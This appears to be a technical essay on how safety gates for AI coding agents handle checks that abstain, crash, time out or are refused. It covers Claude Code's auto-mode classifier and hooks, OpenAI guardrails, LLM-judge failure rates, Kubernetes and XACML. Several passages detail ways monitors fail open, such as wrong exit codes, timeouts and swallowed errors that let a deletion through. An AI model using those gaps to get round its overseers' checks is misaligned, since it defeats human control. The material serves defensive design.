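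In interactive sessions, the transcript marks a check that returned no verdict with a dim line under the tool call, stating that the check "had no usable answer". Older versions displayed a red error message. A hook that runs after each denial gets a more convenient record, the reason for the denial. If the classifier gave a verdict, the reason usually names the matched rule. If the answer was unreadable or a filter refused the request, the reason states that auto mode "could not evaluate this action". If the model was down, it reads "Classifier unavailable". The messages for unreadable answers and refusals begin with the same words, but a retry helps only with unreadable answers, so a log should keep the whole message.

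Claude Code returns to prompting the user after repeated blocks, which is meant to catch an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. A refused request to the classifier isn't evidence of that, and since version 2.1.225 Claude Code hasn't counted it as a block. Earlier versions counted it and sent the agent the same rejection message as for a real block, which implied that the classifier had found the action unsafe when it had never assessed it.

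The text that set off the filter stays in the conversation, so the filter will refuse later requests too. Because of the exemption, these refusals never bring back the human prompts, however many there are. The agent can still read files and make most edits inside the project, because those actions skip the classifier. But to get the deletion approved, the user has to notice the problem and either switch to a mode that asks for permission or start a new conversation.

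When the server does the reviewing, Claude Code has a separate limit for failures. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it ends the agent's turn and displays a message. Before version 2.1.280 it had no such limit, so during an outage an agent could keep proposing actions and the harness would keep denying them. A separate limit seems better than leaving failures uncounted, because the user learns that the check is down and nobody mistakes the failures for bad behavior by the agent.

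A smaller difference is in how Claude Code handles retries. When auto mode denies a call, a hook can return a hint that the agent may try again. According to Anthropic, Claude Code ignores this hint after an unreadable answer or a refusal, because the rejection message already indicates whether to retry. After a refusal, a retry would only send the same text to the same filter. The documented exceptions for the hint, the notification and the list don't include an unavailable model, so denials for that reason presumably follow the ordinary rules.

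How long a denial lasts can also depend on its cause. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Code as storing the classifier's decisions on network connections and reusing them. If the classifier had judged a connection unsafe, the denial lasted until the end of the agent's turn or, in automated sessions, for the rest of the run. If the conversation had been too long to review, the denial lasted only until new content arrived or compaction shortened the conversation. The shorter duration makes sense because such a denial isn't based on any judgment about the connection. By late November, Anthropic had changed the procedure so that the classifier reviews a command together with the addresses it needs, and an approval applies only to that command.

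If compaction doesn't shorten an overlong conversation enough, a user who is present still gets a permission prompt. Automated runs aborted in this situation when Anthropic described the procedure in May 2026. Now the action doesn't go ahead but the agent keeps working, although a background subagent may stop with an error.

### A subagent's unreviewed work

Agents often hand part of a job to a *subagent*, a second agent that works separately and sends back a report. In auto mode, the classifier reviews the task before the subagent starts, its actions as it works, and the finished work before the main agent reads the report. The last review exists because a subagent with a harmless task may come across planted instructions partway through.

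If the classifier flags the work, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a security warning at the top. It also adds a warning to the report if a safety filter refuses the review. In September, Anthropic described this second warning as a notice that the work was unreviewed and that the main agent should treat it as untrusted. If the classifier's model is unavailable, Claude Code delivers the report with a note to verify the work before acting on it.

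So this review fails open, while the reviews of individual actions fail closed. The difference is reasonable because the subagent has already acted, and withholding its report wouldn't restore any files it had deleted. The classifier also had a chance to stop the subagent's riskier actions as they came up.

But the warning protects the user only if the main agent takes it seriously. Suppose the subagent reports that it has backed up `old-results`, and the main agent proposes the deletion on that basis. The classifier reviews the new command without reading tool output, so it probably sees neither the report nor the warning. It can still block the deletion if the user's request doesn't cover it, but it can't account for the backup being unverified.

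### How often judges give no usable verdict

Anthropic reported that, in an early test, its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones. The published results don't include how often the classifier returned no verdict, which could matter more to users than the wrong blocks. If 1% of requests failed, those failures would stop more than twice as many ordinary actions as the mistaken verdicts did.

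The nearest measurements come from research on language-model judges, which assess other models' text rather than an agent's actions. *JudgeSense* gave 25 judges four tasks: checking whether statements are true, rating summaries for coherence, choosing the more relevant of two passages about COVID-19, and choosing the better of two chatbot answers. In about 70% of judge-task combinations, fewer than 1% of replies were malformed. Only two combinations had any refusals, and in both an Anthropic model was judging the COVID-19 passages.

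| Refused / malformed | True statements | Summaries | COVID-19 passages | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1.0% | 0% / 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 5.1% / 0% | 0% / 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0% | 24.7% / 22.4% | 0% / 43.2% |

Sonnet gave no usable verdict on 47% of its attempts at the COVID-19 passages, although it almost always gave one on statements and summaries. Its failure rate on chatbot answers was 43.2%, but that figure is less certain because the run stopped after 44 of 260 rows. An operator who tested Sonnet only on summaries would have concluded that it never fails. How a program accesses the model also matters. When the researchers ran Haiku inside an agent harness instead of calling it directly, none of its answers was malformed.

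With failure rates this high, the score depends mostly on how the analyst counts the missing verdicts. Suppose Sonnet chose the right passage in 90% of its readable replies. Its accuracy is 90% if the analyst drops the unreadable replies, about 48% if they count as wrong and about 95% if they count as right. Missing verdicts can also look like a strong bias toward one answer. On the chatbot answers, only 4.5% of Sonnet's recorded choices were for the first answer, which *JudgeSense* attributes to replies that the parser couldn't read.

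Menezes and colleagues found a case in which dropped verdicts had gone unnoticed for a long time. They were evaluating a small language model for Brazilian Portuguese on questions graded by a judge model, including six in the safety category. The judge refused to score two of the six, whatever the answer was. The evaluation dropped both, so the safety score rested on only four questions. The researchers corrected eight earlier reports. None of the previous studies of judges they reviewed had described this mechanism.

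With so few questions, the default can change the result a lot. Suppose a model averages 8 out of 10 on the four questions that received scores. Dropping the two refusals gives a safety score of 8. Counting each as 1 lowers it to 5.7, and counting each as 10 raises it to 8.7. If the refusals are dropped, the developers could fix a dangerous answer to one of those two questions, or introduce one, without changing the score, so dropping them is less neutral than it looks.

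*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, counts three empty responses from the models it tested as safe refusals. That is reasonable, because an empty reply gives the user nothing harmful. The same default would be a mistake for a judge, because an empty judgment doesn't show that the text under review was safe. The benchmark also has a separate keyword-based refusal rate, which counts an empty response only if it satisfies the keyword rule, so the same response can count as a refusal in one statistic and not in the other.

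All these figures come from general-purpose models. A dedicated guard model that can output only "safe" or "unsafe" has fewer ways to refuse or give an unreadable reply, so its failure rate may be lower, but published measurements are scarce. A narrow task doesn't guarantee readable output. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, the judge that gave 55 malformed replies to 300 items was applying a written safety policy.

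### Why harmful content may cause more failures

Some failures are unrelated to what the agent is doing. An expired login or an overloaded server is as likely to stop the review of a harmless command as of a harmful one. Other failures depend on the content under review, and there are reasons to expect more of them when that content is dangerous.

The most direct reason a safety check returns no verdict is that it has to read the material that safety filters look for. A filter may not distinguish a request to do something harmful from a request to judge whether something is harmful, because much of the text is the same. The two questions that Menezes and colleagues' judge refused are consistent with this. It refused them regardless of the answer it was judging, so even a model that had properly declined the dangerous request would have received no score. Two questions are far too few to estimate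 a rate.

The design of a check can have a similar effect. When Anthropic first described auto mode, its classifier had a quick first stage that answered only yes or no, and a second stage that reasoned at greater length about the actions the first had flagged. The first stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions but 93.4% of the 52 dangerous ones, so nearly every dangerous action needed a second request. If 1% of requests failed at random, about 1.1% of ordinary actions would end without a verdict, compared with 1.9% of dangerous ones. The real difference might be larger, because the second stage writes more text and is therefore more likely to hit a timeout or a length limit. A failure rate measured on ordinary traffic would therefore underestimate the rate on dangerous actions, though the design saves a lot of computing and may well be worth using.

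A refusal isn't a reliable sign that the action is harmful, even though failures may be more common on harmful content. Sonnet refused about a quarter of the time on the COVID-19 passages, which came from a standard test of search engines. Filters react to topics, and people who work on medicine or computer security routinely write about sensitive ones. In Claude Code, the text that sets off the filter may also come from much earlier in the conversation and have no connection to the action under review. For this reason, the harness sends the agent a message that the denial isn't a judgment on its action.

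An operator can measure the effect by running the check on actions that people have already labeled harmful or harmless, then comparing how often it fails to return a verdict in each group. The comparison should count each cause of failure separately. An outage during the test would raise both failure rates and could hide a difference in refusals, while a difference in timeouts might only mean that the harmful examples were longer.

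## How interfaces carry or lose the difference

If the deletion rule crashes while reading its list of protected directories, the signal the gate receives depends on how the rule reports its results. Five kinds of signal are common, and many systems mix them.

| Signal | How the rule abstains | What a crash looks like to the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no value | It returns the same value as for an approval. | No value arrives, and the surrounding code may replace it with "no problem found". |
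| Exit code | It ends with the code for "no decision", often 0. | Usually an unexpected code, but 0 if the script ignores the error and carries on. |
| Named result | It returns a name such as "no opinion". | An error result, if the list of names has one and some program fills it in. |
| Verdict with a separate status | It reports that it finished and leaves the verdict empty. | The status is "failed", but the verdict field may still hold a harmless-looking default. |
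| Exception | It returns normally, without a verdict. | An exception interrupts the gate, unless other code catches it first. |

### A true/false tripwire

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents in Python or TypeScript, a guardrail function returns a true/false value called a *tripwire*. If it is true, the run stops with a special exception, and if it is false, the run continues. A deletion rule written this way would return false both for a directory on its deletable list and for a test command it doesn't cover.

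In OpenAI's example, a customer-support agent shouldn't do math homework, so its guardrail uses a second model to check whether the user wants homework help. The two published versions handle a missing answer differently. The TypeScript version sets the tripwire to true only if the answer's homework field is exactly `true`, so a missing answer makes the tripwire false and the run continues. The Python version reads the field directly, so a missing answer raises an error. Both are natural ways to write the function, and the difference may well be accidental. With a yes/no value, a programmer can easily set the policy for failed checks without thinking about failures.

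If the guardrail function raises an error, the SDK passes an exception to the program that started the run, and the run ends. This exception's type differs from that of the tripwire exception. OpenAI's example prints "Guardrail blocked the request" only for the tripwire exception, so users can tell a crash from a blocked request. A program that caught every exception and printed that message would report an outage as a series of blocked requests.

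Stopping the run also helps only if the guardrail finishes before the agent acts. Developers can run a guardrail in parallel with the agent to save time. The agent may then delete `old-results` before the guardrail crashes, and the exception stops only the remaining work.

### Exit codes in Claude Code

A command hook in Claude Code is a program that receives the proposed tool call as JSON, a standard text format for structured data. It replies through what it prints and through its exit code, the number that every program leaves behind when it ends. For a hook that runs before a tool call, Anthropic gives the codes these meanings:

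- **0** means success. If the hook printed nothing, it has no decision, and the call goes through the ordinary permission steps.
- **2** blocks the call. The agent receives the hook's error output as the reason.
- **Any other code** is by default a non-blocking error. The user sees a notice, but the hook doesn't stop the call.

An abstention and a crash therefore have the same effect on the call, and only the notice distinguishes them. Someone writing a hook can easily make the mistake of using code 1 to mean "no", because Unix programs conventionally use it for failure. Anthropic warns that a hook meant to enforce a policy should exit with 2.

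Code 2 has the opposite problem, since some programs use it for their own errors. Python exits with 2 if it can't find the script it was told to run, so a hook configured as `python3 check.py` would block every matching call when the file is missing, as if the rule had denied them all. Node, which runs JavaScript, exits with 1 in the same situation, so an equivalent hook would let them all through. Claude Code makes an exception for hooks that run when the agent tries to finish, where code 2 sends the agent back to work, but not for hooks on tool calls. If a finish hook exits with 2 and outputs only a missing-file error, Claude Code treats the result as a non-blocking error.

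The hook's printed output can also change the result. If the hook exits with code 1 but prints valid JSON, Claude Code by default ignores the exit code and follows the JSON. With exit code 2, the call stays blocked even if the JSON contains an approval.

A correct denial can get lost too. Suppose the deletion rule exits with code 0 and prints a valid denial, but the user's shell prints a greeting first. The output no longer begins with a brace, so Claude Code reads all of it as plain text. It treats plain text with code 0 as success without a decision and shows the user no error.

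Hooks can also be web services, which return an HTTP status code instead of an exit code. A success status with an empty body means "no decision". Claude Code treats every status outside the success range as a non-blocking error, so "403 Forbidden", the usual HTTP code for refusing a request, doesn't block the call. To deny the deletion, the service has to return a success status and put the denial in the body.

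### Decisions in JSON

A hook that prints JSON can return one of four decisions before a tool call. *Allow* usually skips the permission prompt, but the user's fixed deny and ask rules still apply. *Deny* stops the call, and *ask* sends it to the user. *Defer* ends the agent's turn so that the program running Claude Code can collect an answer and resume the call later.

Despite its name, defer is closer to a delayed request for review than to an abstention. It works only in non-interactive runs, and only if the agent made a single tool call in that turn. Otherwise Claude Code logs a warning and ignores the decision, so a hook that returns defer to hold the deletion has no more effect than one that prints nothing.

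A hook abstains by leaving the decision out, because no value stands for "no decision", and people can read that omission in more than one way. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* covers callback hooks, which are functions inside an application built on Anthropic's Agent SDK. It tells developers to return an empty object "to allow the operation". A later example in the guide returns an explicit allow for read-only tools and an empty object for all others, which leaves those other tools to the normal permission checks. The second usage matches what Claude Code does. A developer who relied on the first description might believe that the deletion rule had approved commands it never assessed.

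The guide also advises developers to catch errors inside a hook. In its example, a function reports each completed tool call to a web service, catches any error and returns an empty object. That works well for a notification, but in the deletion rule the same pattern would turn a crash into an abstention before Claude Code could detect it.

Hooks that query a language model have an even narrower interface. The model answers with a true-or-false field named `ok`, so it has to return true for any command outside the rule's scope. The field is also easy to misread, since "true" could mean that the action is acceptable or that the rule's condition holds. This confusion may have caused a bug that Anthropic fixed in October 2026, in which hooks worded as instructions, such as "Block commands that…", allowed commands they should have blocked.

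### What a timeout means

A command hook that runs before a tool call has ten minutes to answer by default. If it takes longer, Claude Code cancels it, discards its output and sends the call through the ordinary permission steps. Anthropic tells users, "don't count on a stalled hook to act as a gate". Callback hooks differ in some of these respects.

| What the agent or user is doing | Command hook times out | Callback hook times out |
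|---|---|---|
| Calling a tool | The hook doesn't block the call | The call is blocked |
| Submitting a prompt | The prompt reaches the agent | The prompt is blocked |
| Finishing the turn | No decision, so the agent can stop | No decision, so the agent can stop |
| Switching models | The switch is blocked | The switch is blocked |

Anthropic says it blocks a prompt because the callback may be enforcing a policy. For model switches, it explains that "A hook that doesn't answer hasn't approved the switch." The same argument applies to a command hook that guards against deletions, so a hook's type doesn't reliably show how much protection its user expects. Blocking the agent from finishing, however, would keep it working because of a hook that may never answer.

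The gate also has to tell the agent what happened. When a callback times out before a tool call, Claude Code now tells the agent that the hook didn't respond. Earlier versions reported the timeout as a rejection by the user. The call was equally safe in both cases, but the false report caused unattended sessions to stop and wait for input.

### Making a failed hook block the action

On October 8, 2026, Anthropic added a setting for command and HTTP hooks, `onFailure: "block"`. Callback hooks received a similar option on November 3. For command and HTTP hooks, Anthropic counts these as failures:

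- The command can't start, for example because the program doesn't exist.
- The hook exits with a code other than 0 or 2, even if it printed JSON that allows the action.
- The connection to an HTTP hook fails, or the reply has a status outside the success range.
- The hook reaches its time limit.
- The output is invalid JSON or doesn't fit the expected format. For an HTTP hook, any reply that is neither empty nor a JSON object also counts.

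In a test from Anthropic's documentation, the user sets up a hook that runs `node` on a missing script, `check-command.js`, before every shell command, and sets `onFailure` to `"block"`. The user then asks the agent to run `ls`, which only lists files. Node starts, fails to find the script and exits with 1. Claude Code blocks `ls` and shows an error that contains `failed; blocking because onFailure is "block"` and Node's message about the missing file. Without the setting, the same hook produces a non-blocking error and `ls` runs.

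Anyone who adapts this test should check for that message as well as the block. If the hook runs a missing Python script, Python exits with code 2, which blocks `ls` with or without the setting, so the test would appear to succeed even if the user had misspelled `onFailure`. They should also test a stalled hook separately, for which the message reads "timed out" instead of "failed".

The setting can't detect an error that the script itself ignores. The earlier example script, for instance, still exits with 0 if `jq` is missing. One addition fixes this:

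```bash
COMMAND=$(jq -r '.tool_input.command') || exit 1
```

If `jq` fails, the script now exits with 1, and the `onFailure: "block"` setting makes Claude Code block the command. Ending the line with `exit 2` instead would also block the command, even in versions without that setting, but Claude Code would treat the result as the rule's own denial.

Plain text doesn't count as a failure either, so a denial is still missed if a greeting comes before it. The setting also has no effect on hooks that run in the background, since the action doesn't wait for them. Similarly, if an ordinary hook starts a background process to make the decision and then exits, Claude Code stops reading shortly afterwards, and a denial that arrives later doesn't block anything.

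The default response to a hook failure can depend on what other software is installed. On Windows, Claude Code runs some hooks in Git Bash, a Unix-style command shell, if it is available. Otherwise, a hook that fails before a tool call can block that call. Installing Git for Windows may therefore change a hook from failing closed to failing open without anyone editing it. Writing `"block"` or `"continue"` in the configuration removes this dependence.

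These two values are the only choices, so Claude Code can't ask a person about the deletion because the hook failed, though that might be the most useful response while a user is present. A wrapper script can add this option by running the real rule and printing an *ask* decision if it detects an error. The wrapper can fail too, so it still needs the `onFailure` setting.

Claude Code's plugin hooks are JavaScript functions that run inside its own process. Since mid-October 2026, Claude Code has refused an action, without needing a setting to do so, if it can't pass the action to the hook or the hook can't return its answer. If the tool has already run, Claude Code withholds the result from the agent.

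### A status beside the verdict

OpenAI Guardrails, a separate library from the Agents SDK, adds checks to an application's requests to a model. Its result format distinguishes a check that didn't run properly from one that ran and found nothing. Each result contains a tripwire value, and the format also defines an `executionFailed` field to report a failure and another field for the original exception. The Python version rejects a result that reports a failure without an exception.

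By default, if a guardrail fails to run, the library sets the tripwire to false and continues, which makes the difference easy to miss. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode, although it fails open in the sense defined earlier. A stricter mode, "fail-secure", raises an exception instead. OpenAI's example of a failure is an invalid model name, which would make the guardrail fail on every request. An application that reads only the tripwire would then receive a clean result every time. OpenAI gives stricter advice for agents that do cybersecurity work, which it says should fail closed if the review times out or becomes unavailable.

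Mend, a security company, documents a library with the same two modes. Its enforcement field stays false after a failure because "an execution error is not treated as a safety violation". A crash doesn't show that a request was harmful, so it's fair not to record a violation, but "false" also suggests that the check found the request acceptable. Mend tells developers to inspect the failure field if their application needs to react to failures. Leaving the enforcement field empty would be safer, because code that expected a value would be more likely to break during testing.

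When an interface reports failures as exceptions, a program has to handle them somewhere or stop. OpenAI's *Exceptions* lists separate types for a triggered tripwire, a configuration mistake, an unregistered guardrail and a failure while running. All four are subtypes of `GuardrailError`, so a single line that catches `GuardrailError` can merge denials with failures again.

A program can also use an exception's type to choose what to do next, without interpreting the error message. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.exceptions*, part of the documentation for its guardrail library, lists separate exceptions for timeouts, rate limits, failed authentication, inputs that exceed the model's context window and invalid responses.

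### "No opinion" in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many computers, has a named result for abstentions. Its control server uses *authorizers* to decide whether a user may make a request, and each returns allow, deny or "no opinion". The server consults them in order and stops at the first allow or deny. If they all return "no opinion", it rejects the request. An authorizer can therefore leave a request to the others without approving it.

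An outside service can act as an authorizer through a *webhook*, an HTTP request that the control server sends to it. The reply has two true/false fields, `allowed` and `denied`. If both are false, the service has no opinion. A separate text field can report an evaluation error, even alongside a decision, because a service that fails to load one of a user's roles may still find another role that permits the request.

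If the webhook times out or returns a malformed reply, Kubernetes follows a failure policy. `Deny` rejects the request, while `NoOpinion` passes it to the next authorizer as if the webhook had abstained. The configuration format that offers this choice has no default, so administrators have to pick one.

Turning a failure into "no opinion" can be safe, depending on what the service is for. If the service only grants extra permissions, users lose those permissions when it fails, and any request that depended on them is rejected. But when a service meant to deny certain deletions fails under `NoOpinion`, a later authorizer that would permit those deletions does so. The deletion rule in the running example is mostly of the second kind, because its main purpose is to stop deletions that other checks might allow.

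After authorizing a request, Kubernetes can send its content to *admission webhooks*, for example to enforce rules about how software must be configured. A webhook can only allow or reject the request. The administrator therefore lists the operations and object types that each webhook covers, and the server calls it only for those, so that it doesn't have to approve requests outside its scope. This means the server decides that a check is "not applicable" before the check starts.

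Their failure policy also has two values. Under `Fail`, the default in the current version of the interface, the server rejects a request if it can't get a valid answer from the webhook. Under `Ignore`, the request continues as though the webhook had allowed it. In both stages, the administrator sets the policy in the server's configuration, outside the service's code. This is the right place for it, because a crashed service can't carry out its own failure policy.

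### Temporary and permanent errors in email

Email systems have had separate names for abstentions and failures since at least 2006, in a standard called SPF (Sender Policy Framework). The owner of a domain publishes a record of the servers that may send its mail. A server that receives a message looks up this record to see whether the sender is on it. It can reach a position, such as *pass* or *fail*, or return one of four other results:

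- *None* means that it found no record to apply, for example because the domain hasn't published one.
- *Neutral* means that the record exists but its owner takes no position on this sender.
- *Temperror* means that the lookup ran into a temporary problem, so a later attempt may succeed.
- *Permerror* means that the record itself is faulty and somebody has to repair it.

In SPF, "none" and "neutral" are abstentions, and the two errors, "temperror" and "permerror", are evaluation failures. (XACML, a standard for access control, also separates a policy that doesn't apply from one that couldn't be evaluated.) SPF requires receivers to treat neutral exactly like none, so that domain owners aren't penalized for testing a record. The separate names still help people investigate delivery problems. A gate can likewise record two results separately even if it handles them the same way.

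A receiver can use the distinction between temporary and permanent errors to decide whether to try again. After a temperror, the receiver can reject the message with a code that means the sending server should retry later. Repeating the check doesn't fix a permerror, which also occurs if a record needs more than ten further lookups.

The same result can mean different things in different places. An SPF record can refer to another domain's record, such as that of a company that sends newsletters. If the second domain has no record, the result is *permerror* rather than *none*, because the first record depended on it. Likewise, a missing verdict on `rm -rf old-results` is normal for the secrets rule but points to a fault in the deletion rule.

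### A result format for the deletion example

A small record can carry all of these distinctions. If the deletion rule crashes, the gate should end up with something like this:

```json
{
  "check": "deletion-rule, version 14",
  "action": "fingerprint of the exact tool call",
  "status": "failed",
  "value": "crashed",
  "score": null,
  "message": "Could not read the list of protected directories"
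}
```

| Field | Contents | Why the gate needs it |
|---|---|---|
| `check` | The name of the check and the version of its rules | The gate can compare the results with its list of expected checks, and an operator can find every result from a faulty version. |
| `action` | A short code computed from the full tool call | It shows which command the check examined. |
| `status` | `verdict`, `abstained` or `failed` | The gate can separate a working check from a broken one without interpreting text. |
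| `value` | A detail that depends on the status | It determines the response, such as a retry or escalation. |
| `score` | The check's probability of harm, if it produced one | An empty score prevents a default such as 0.5 from looking like real uncertainty. |
| `message` | An explanation for people and for the agent | It helps with repairs. The gate shouldn't base decisions on its wording. |

Each status permits only certain values. A verdict is `allow`, `deny` or `ask`. An abstention is `not_applicable` or `uncertain`. A failure is `not_started`, `timeout`, `crashed`, `invalid_output`, `incomplete_input` or `refused`. The format therefore cannot record an approval from a failed check, whereas a separate tripwire field can hold "false" beside a failure. The gate can also use the failure value to determine whether a retry is likely to help.

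A crashed check can't write its own failure record, so the gate must. Before starting the checks, the gate creates a record for each one it expects, with the status `failed` and the value `not_started`. It updates the value if the check later crashes or times out. Only a valid reply from the check can replace the record with a verdict or an abstention.

The fingerprint can catch errors that the check misses, but only if the check computes it from the command it extracted. In the script without `jq`, that command is an empty string. Its fingerprint doesn't match that of `rm -rf old-results`, so the gate rejects the abstention and keeps the failure. The same comparison catches a result for a command that a hook has since changed. It doesn't detect when a conversation has been shortened, so the gate records `incomplete_input` only if the harness reports the cut.

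Code that reads the record should look for the results it accepts and treat everything else as a failure. If it looks only for `deny`, then a misspelled value, an empty field or a new value from a later version will let the deletion through.

Claude Code doesn't use this format, but a wrapper script around the deletion rule can translate most of it. For a verdict, the wrapper exits with 0 and prints the matching JSON decision. If the rule doesn't apply, the wrapper exits with 0 and prints nothing. If the rule is uncertain, the wrapper prints *ask*. For a failure, it exits with 1 and writes the message to its error output, with `onFailure` set to `"block"`. The wrapper should save the full record to a log, because Claude Code's exit codes and decisions have no place for the rule's version, the fingerprint or the score.

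## Combining checks when some abstain and some fail

A *combining rule* is the procedure that turns the results of several checks into one decision. It uses only what the checks report, so if the interface reports "no opinion" and "could not evaluate" the same way, even a well-designed rule can't tell them apart.

Suppose a gate combines the results of two rules, one for deletions and one for secrets. The command `rm -rf old-results` passes the deletion rule, and the secrets rule abstains because it has nothing to assess. A different command uploads a file of access keys to an outside server and then deletes the same directory. The deletion rule assesses only the deletion, so it allows this command too. The secrets rule should deny it but crashes. If the secrets rule returns nothing both when it abstains and when it crashes, the gate receives the same input for both commands, which is a single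 approval from the deletion rule.

Running the first command is right because the only rule that covers it has approved it, but running the second is unjustified because the rule that might have stopped it never finished. A deterministic combining rule that gets the same input for both commands must give the same output, so it must be wrong about one of them. Choosing at random would only spread the errors over both.

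How much it matters to distinguish abstention from failure depends on how often the check abstains. Suppose the secrets rule abstains on 970 of 1,000 commands, gives a verdict on 20 and crashes on 10. If the gate lets commands through when it receives no verdict, the 10 can go ahead without this check. If it holds every command without a verdict, it holds 980 commands when the rule failed on only 10. With separate signals, it could hold only those 10.

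Some gates avoid the problem by deciding in advance which checks apply, as Kubernetes does with its admission webhooks. The gate's own configuration then determines when a check doesn't apply, so silence from a check that does apply must be a failure. This works well if a simple filter can describe the check's scope. For the secrets rule, the filter would have to recognize every command that might reveal a password, which is most of what the rule itself does.

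### XACML's four results

XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language) is a standard from the consortium OASIS for writing policies about who may read or change which data. It has separate names for abstentions and failures. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026) contains the current decision logic, which is no longer tied to XML.

An XACML *rule* has a condition and an effect, and the effect is either Permit or Deny. The result depends on what happens when the policy engine evaluates the condition:

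- If the condition is true, the rule returns its effect, **Permit** or **Deny**.
- If the condition is false, the rule returns **NotApplicable**.
- If an error prevents the evaluation, the rule returns **Indeterminate**.

A *policy* groups rules and other policies, and specifies the rule for combining their results. XACML has no result for "ask for review". The nearest equivalent is an *obligation*, an instruction that comes with a Permit or Deny and that the enforcing program must carry out.

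Several things can cause an Indeterminate. *A Formal Language for Specifying Policy Combining Algorithms in Access Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2008) mentions a database that is down, a condition that divides by zero and a request that lacks some information. In one of its examples, one policy denies access to people below a certain income and another permits access to members of a club. If a member sends proof of membership but not their income, the engine can't evaluate the first policy, even though nothing is broken. The combining rule then determines whether the missing income affects the result.

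But missing information doesn't always produce an Indeterminate. By default, the engine represents a missing attribute as an empty collection of values. Suppose a rule denies the deletion of any directory with the label "protected", and the program that looks up labels returns none because of a fault. The rule finds no such label and returns NotApplicable. To get an Indeterminate instead, the rule's author has to set `MustBePresent` to true. Without that setting, a failure can become an abstention before the results are combined.

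### Deny-overrides, step by step

The combining rule closest to what most people expect of a safety gate is *deny-overrides*, in which one denial is enough to stop a request. Its simplest version appears in an email to the XACML committee, Rissanen (2008), *Re: Combining algorithms*:

1. If any result is Deny, return Deny.
2. Otherwise, if any result is Indeterminate, return Indeterminate.
3. Otherwise, if any result is Permit, return Permit.
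4. Otherwise, return NotApplicable.

An abstention never changes the outcome here unless every check abstains. If one check fails and another returns Deny, the outcome is still Deny, because no other result could overturn it. If one check fails, another returns Permit, and no check returns Deny, the outcome is a failure, because the failed check might have denied the request.

Step 2 is sometimes too cautious. Suppose we add an *ownership rule* to the deletion example. The rule allows the agent to delete files it created during the session and otherwise abstains, so it can never deny anything. If the rule crashes while the other checks allow the deletion, its missing answer couldn't have changed the decision, but the four steps still return Indeterminate.

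The extended form of deny-overrides fixes this by recording what a failed check could have returned. Indeterminate{D} means that it could have returned Deny but not Permit, Indeterminate{P} means the reverse, and Indeterminate{DP} means that either was possible. The engine knows which label to use for a single rule because each rule has only one effect. The procedure now has seven steps:

1. If any result is Deny, return Deny.
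2. Otherwise, if any result is Indeterminate{DP}, return Indeterminate{DP}.
3. Otherwise, if there is an Indeterminate{D} together with a Permit or an Indeterminate{P}, return Indeterminate{DP}.
4. Otherwise, if any result is Indeterminate{D}, return Indeterminate{D}.
5. Otherwise, if any result is Permit, return Permit.
6. Otherwise, if any result is Indeterminate{P}, return Indeterminate{P}.
7. Otherwise, return NotApplicable.

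In the table below, the secrets rule can only deny or abstain, and the ownership rule can only permit or abstain. The deletion rule and the classifier can permit or deny. A dash stands for NotApplicable.

| Secrets rule | Ownership rule | Deletion rule | Classifier | Four steps | Seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Failed | – | Permit | Permit | Indeterminate | Indeterminate{DP} |
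| – | Failed | Permit | Permit | Indeterminate | Permit |
| Failed | – | – | – | Indeterminate | Indeterminate{D} |
| – | – | Permit | Failed | Indeterminate | Indeterminate{DP} |
| – | Failed | Deny | Failed | Deny | Deny |

The first two rows repeat the two cases from the start with the classifier added. The gate can now treat them differently. When the ownership rule fails, the seven steps return Permit despite the failure. When the secrets rule fails and nothing else applies, the result would have been either Deny or NotApplicable had the rule worked. A gate that blocks every command that lacks an approval can therefore block this one without anyone repairing the rule first.

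The extension is less useful for a language-model classifier, because a classifier can return any verdict, so its failure always matters unless another check has denied the action. Most of the benefit comes from narrow fixed rules, and only if their labels are correct. If somebody later adds a denial to the ownership rule but leaves it labeled "can only permit", the gate will ignore failures it should act on. XACML avoids this risk by reading the effect from the rule itself, but a gate for agents usually has to rely on a manually written label.

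### What the extension cost

In XACML 2.0, rules and policies had separate combining procedures. The result of the procedure for rules already depended on whether a failed rule could have returned Permit or Deny. But an Indeterminate result from a policy didn't include this information, so the procedure for policies couldn't use it. Under deny-overrides, that procedure treated every Indeterminate as a Deny.

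Li and colleagues show how this could deny a request that no rule would have denied. One policy contains a deny rule that doesn't apply and a permit rule that fails. A second policy permits the request. The first policy returns Indeterminate, and the procedure for policies treats this as Deny, so the request is denied. If the permit rule had worked, it would have either permitted the request or abstained, and the request would have been permitted in both cases because of the second policy's Permit.

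In the committee's 2008 discussion, Erik Rissanen, who was drafting the new text, felt strongly that a failure should no longer turn into a Deny. But he opposed the three kinds of Indeterminate because he thought they added complexity "for fairly little value". Rich Levinson, another member, argued that the four-step version would make the result depend on how an author had grouped the rules. He gave an example with three rules:

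- One rule returns Permit.
- Another could only permit, but it has failed.
- The last could only deny, and it doesn't apply.

In a single policy, these rules return Permit. If the author moves the last two rules, unchanged, into a separate policy, that policy and the combination of the two policies both return Indeterminate, and the request is no longer permitted. With the extended labels, the new policy returns Indeterminate{P}, and the combination returns Permit again.

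Rissanen agreed that the extended version was more logically consistent and somewhat more intuitive, but he objected that people would find it harder to get right. He was "much more confident" that the four-step version was correct than that the seven-step version was. He also didn't want to offer both, since users would have to choose between two procedures that differed only in how they handled errors.

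The committee adopted the extension in version 3.0. Later work suggests that Rissanen had reason to worry about mistakes. *The Logic of XACML* (Ramli, Nielson and Nielson, 2011) examined two earlier mathematical models of the standard and found that both gave different results from the standard when a rule failed. Still, the engine's programmers have to implement the extra steps only once, while policy authors would have met Levinson's problem every time they reorganized their rules.

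A September 2024 draft of version 4.0, OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language*, keeps the extension's three kinds of Indeterminate and replaces the separate procedures for rules and policies with a single set. It also drops *only-one-applicable*, a combining rule that returned Indeterminate when two policies applied, so that Indeterminate could mean a conflict as well as a failure. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026) is now the XML form of the shared decision model and has the same four results.

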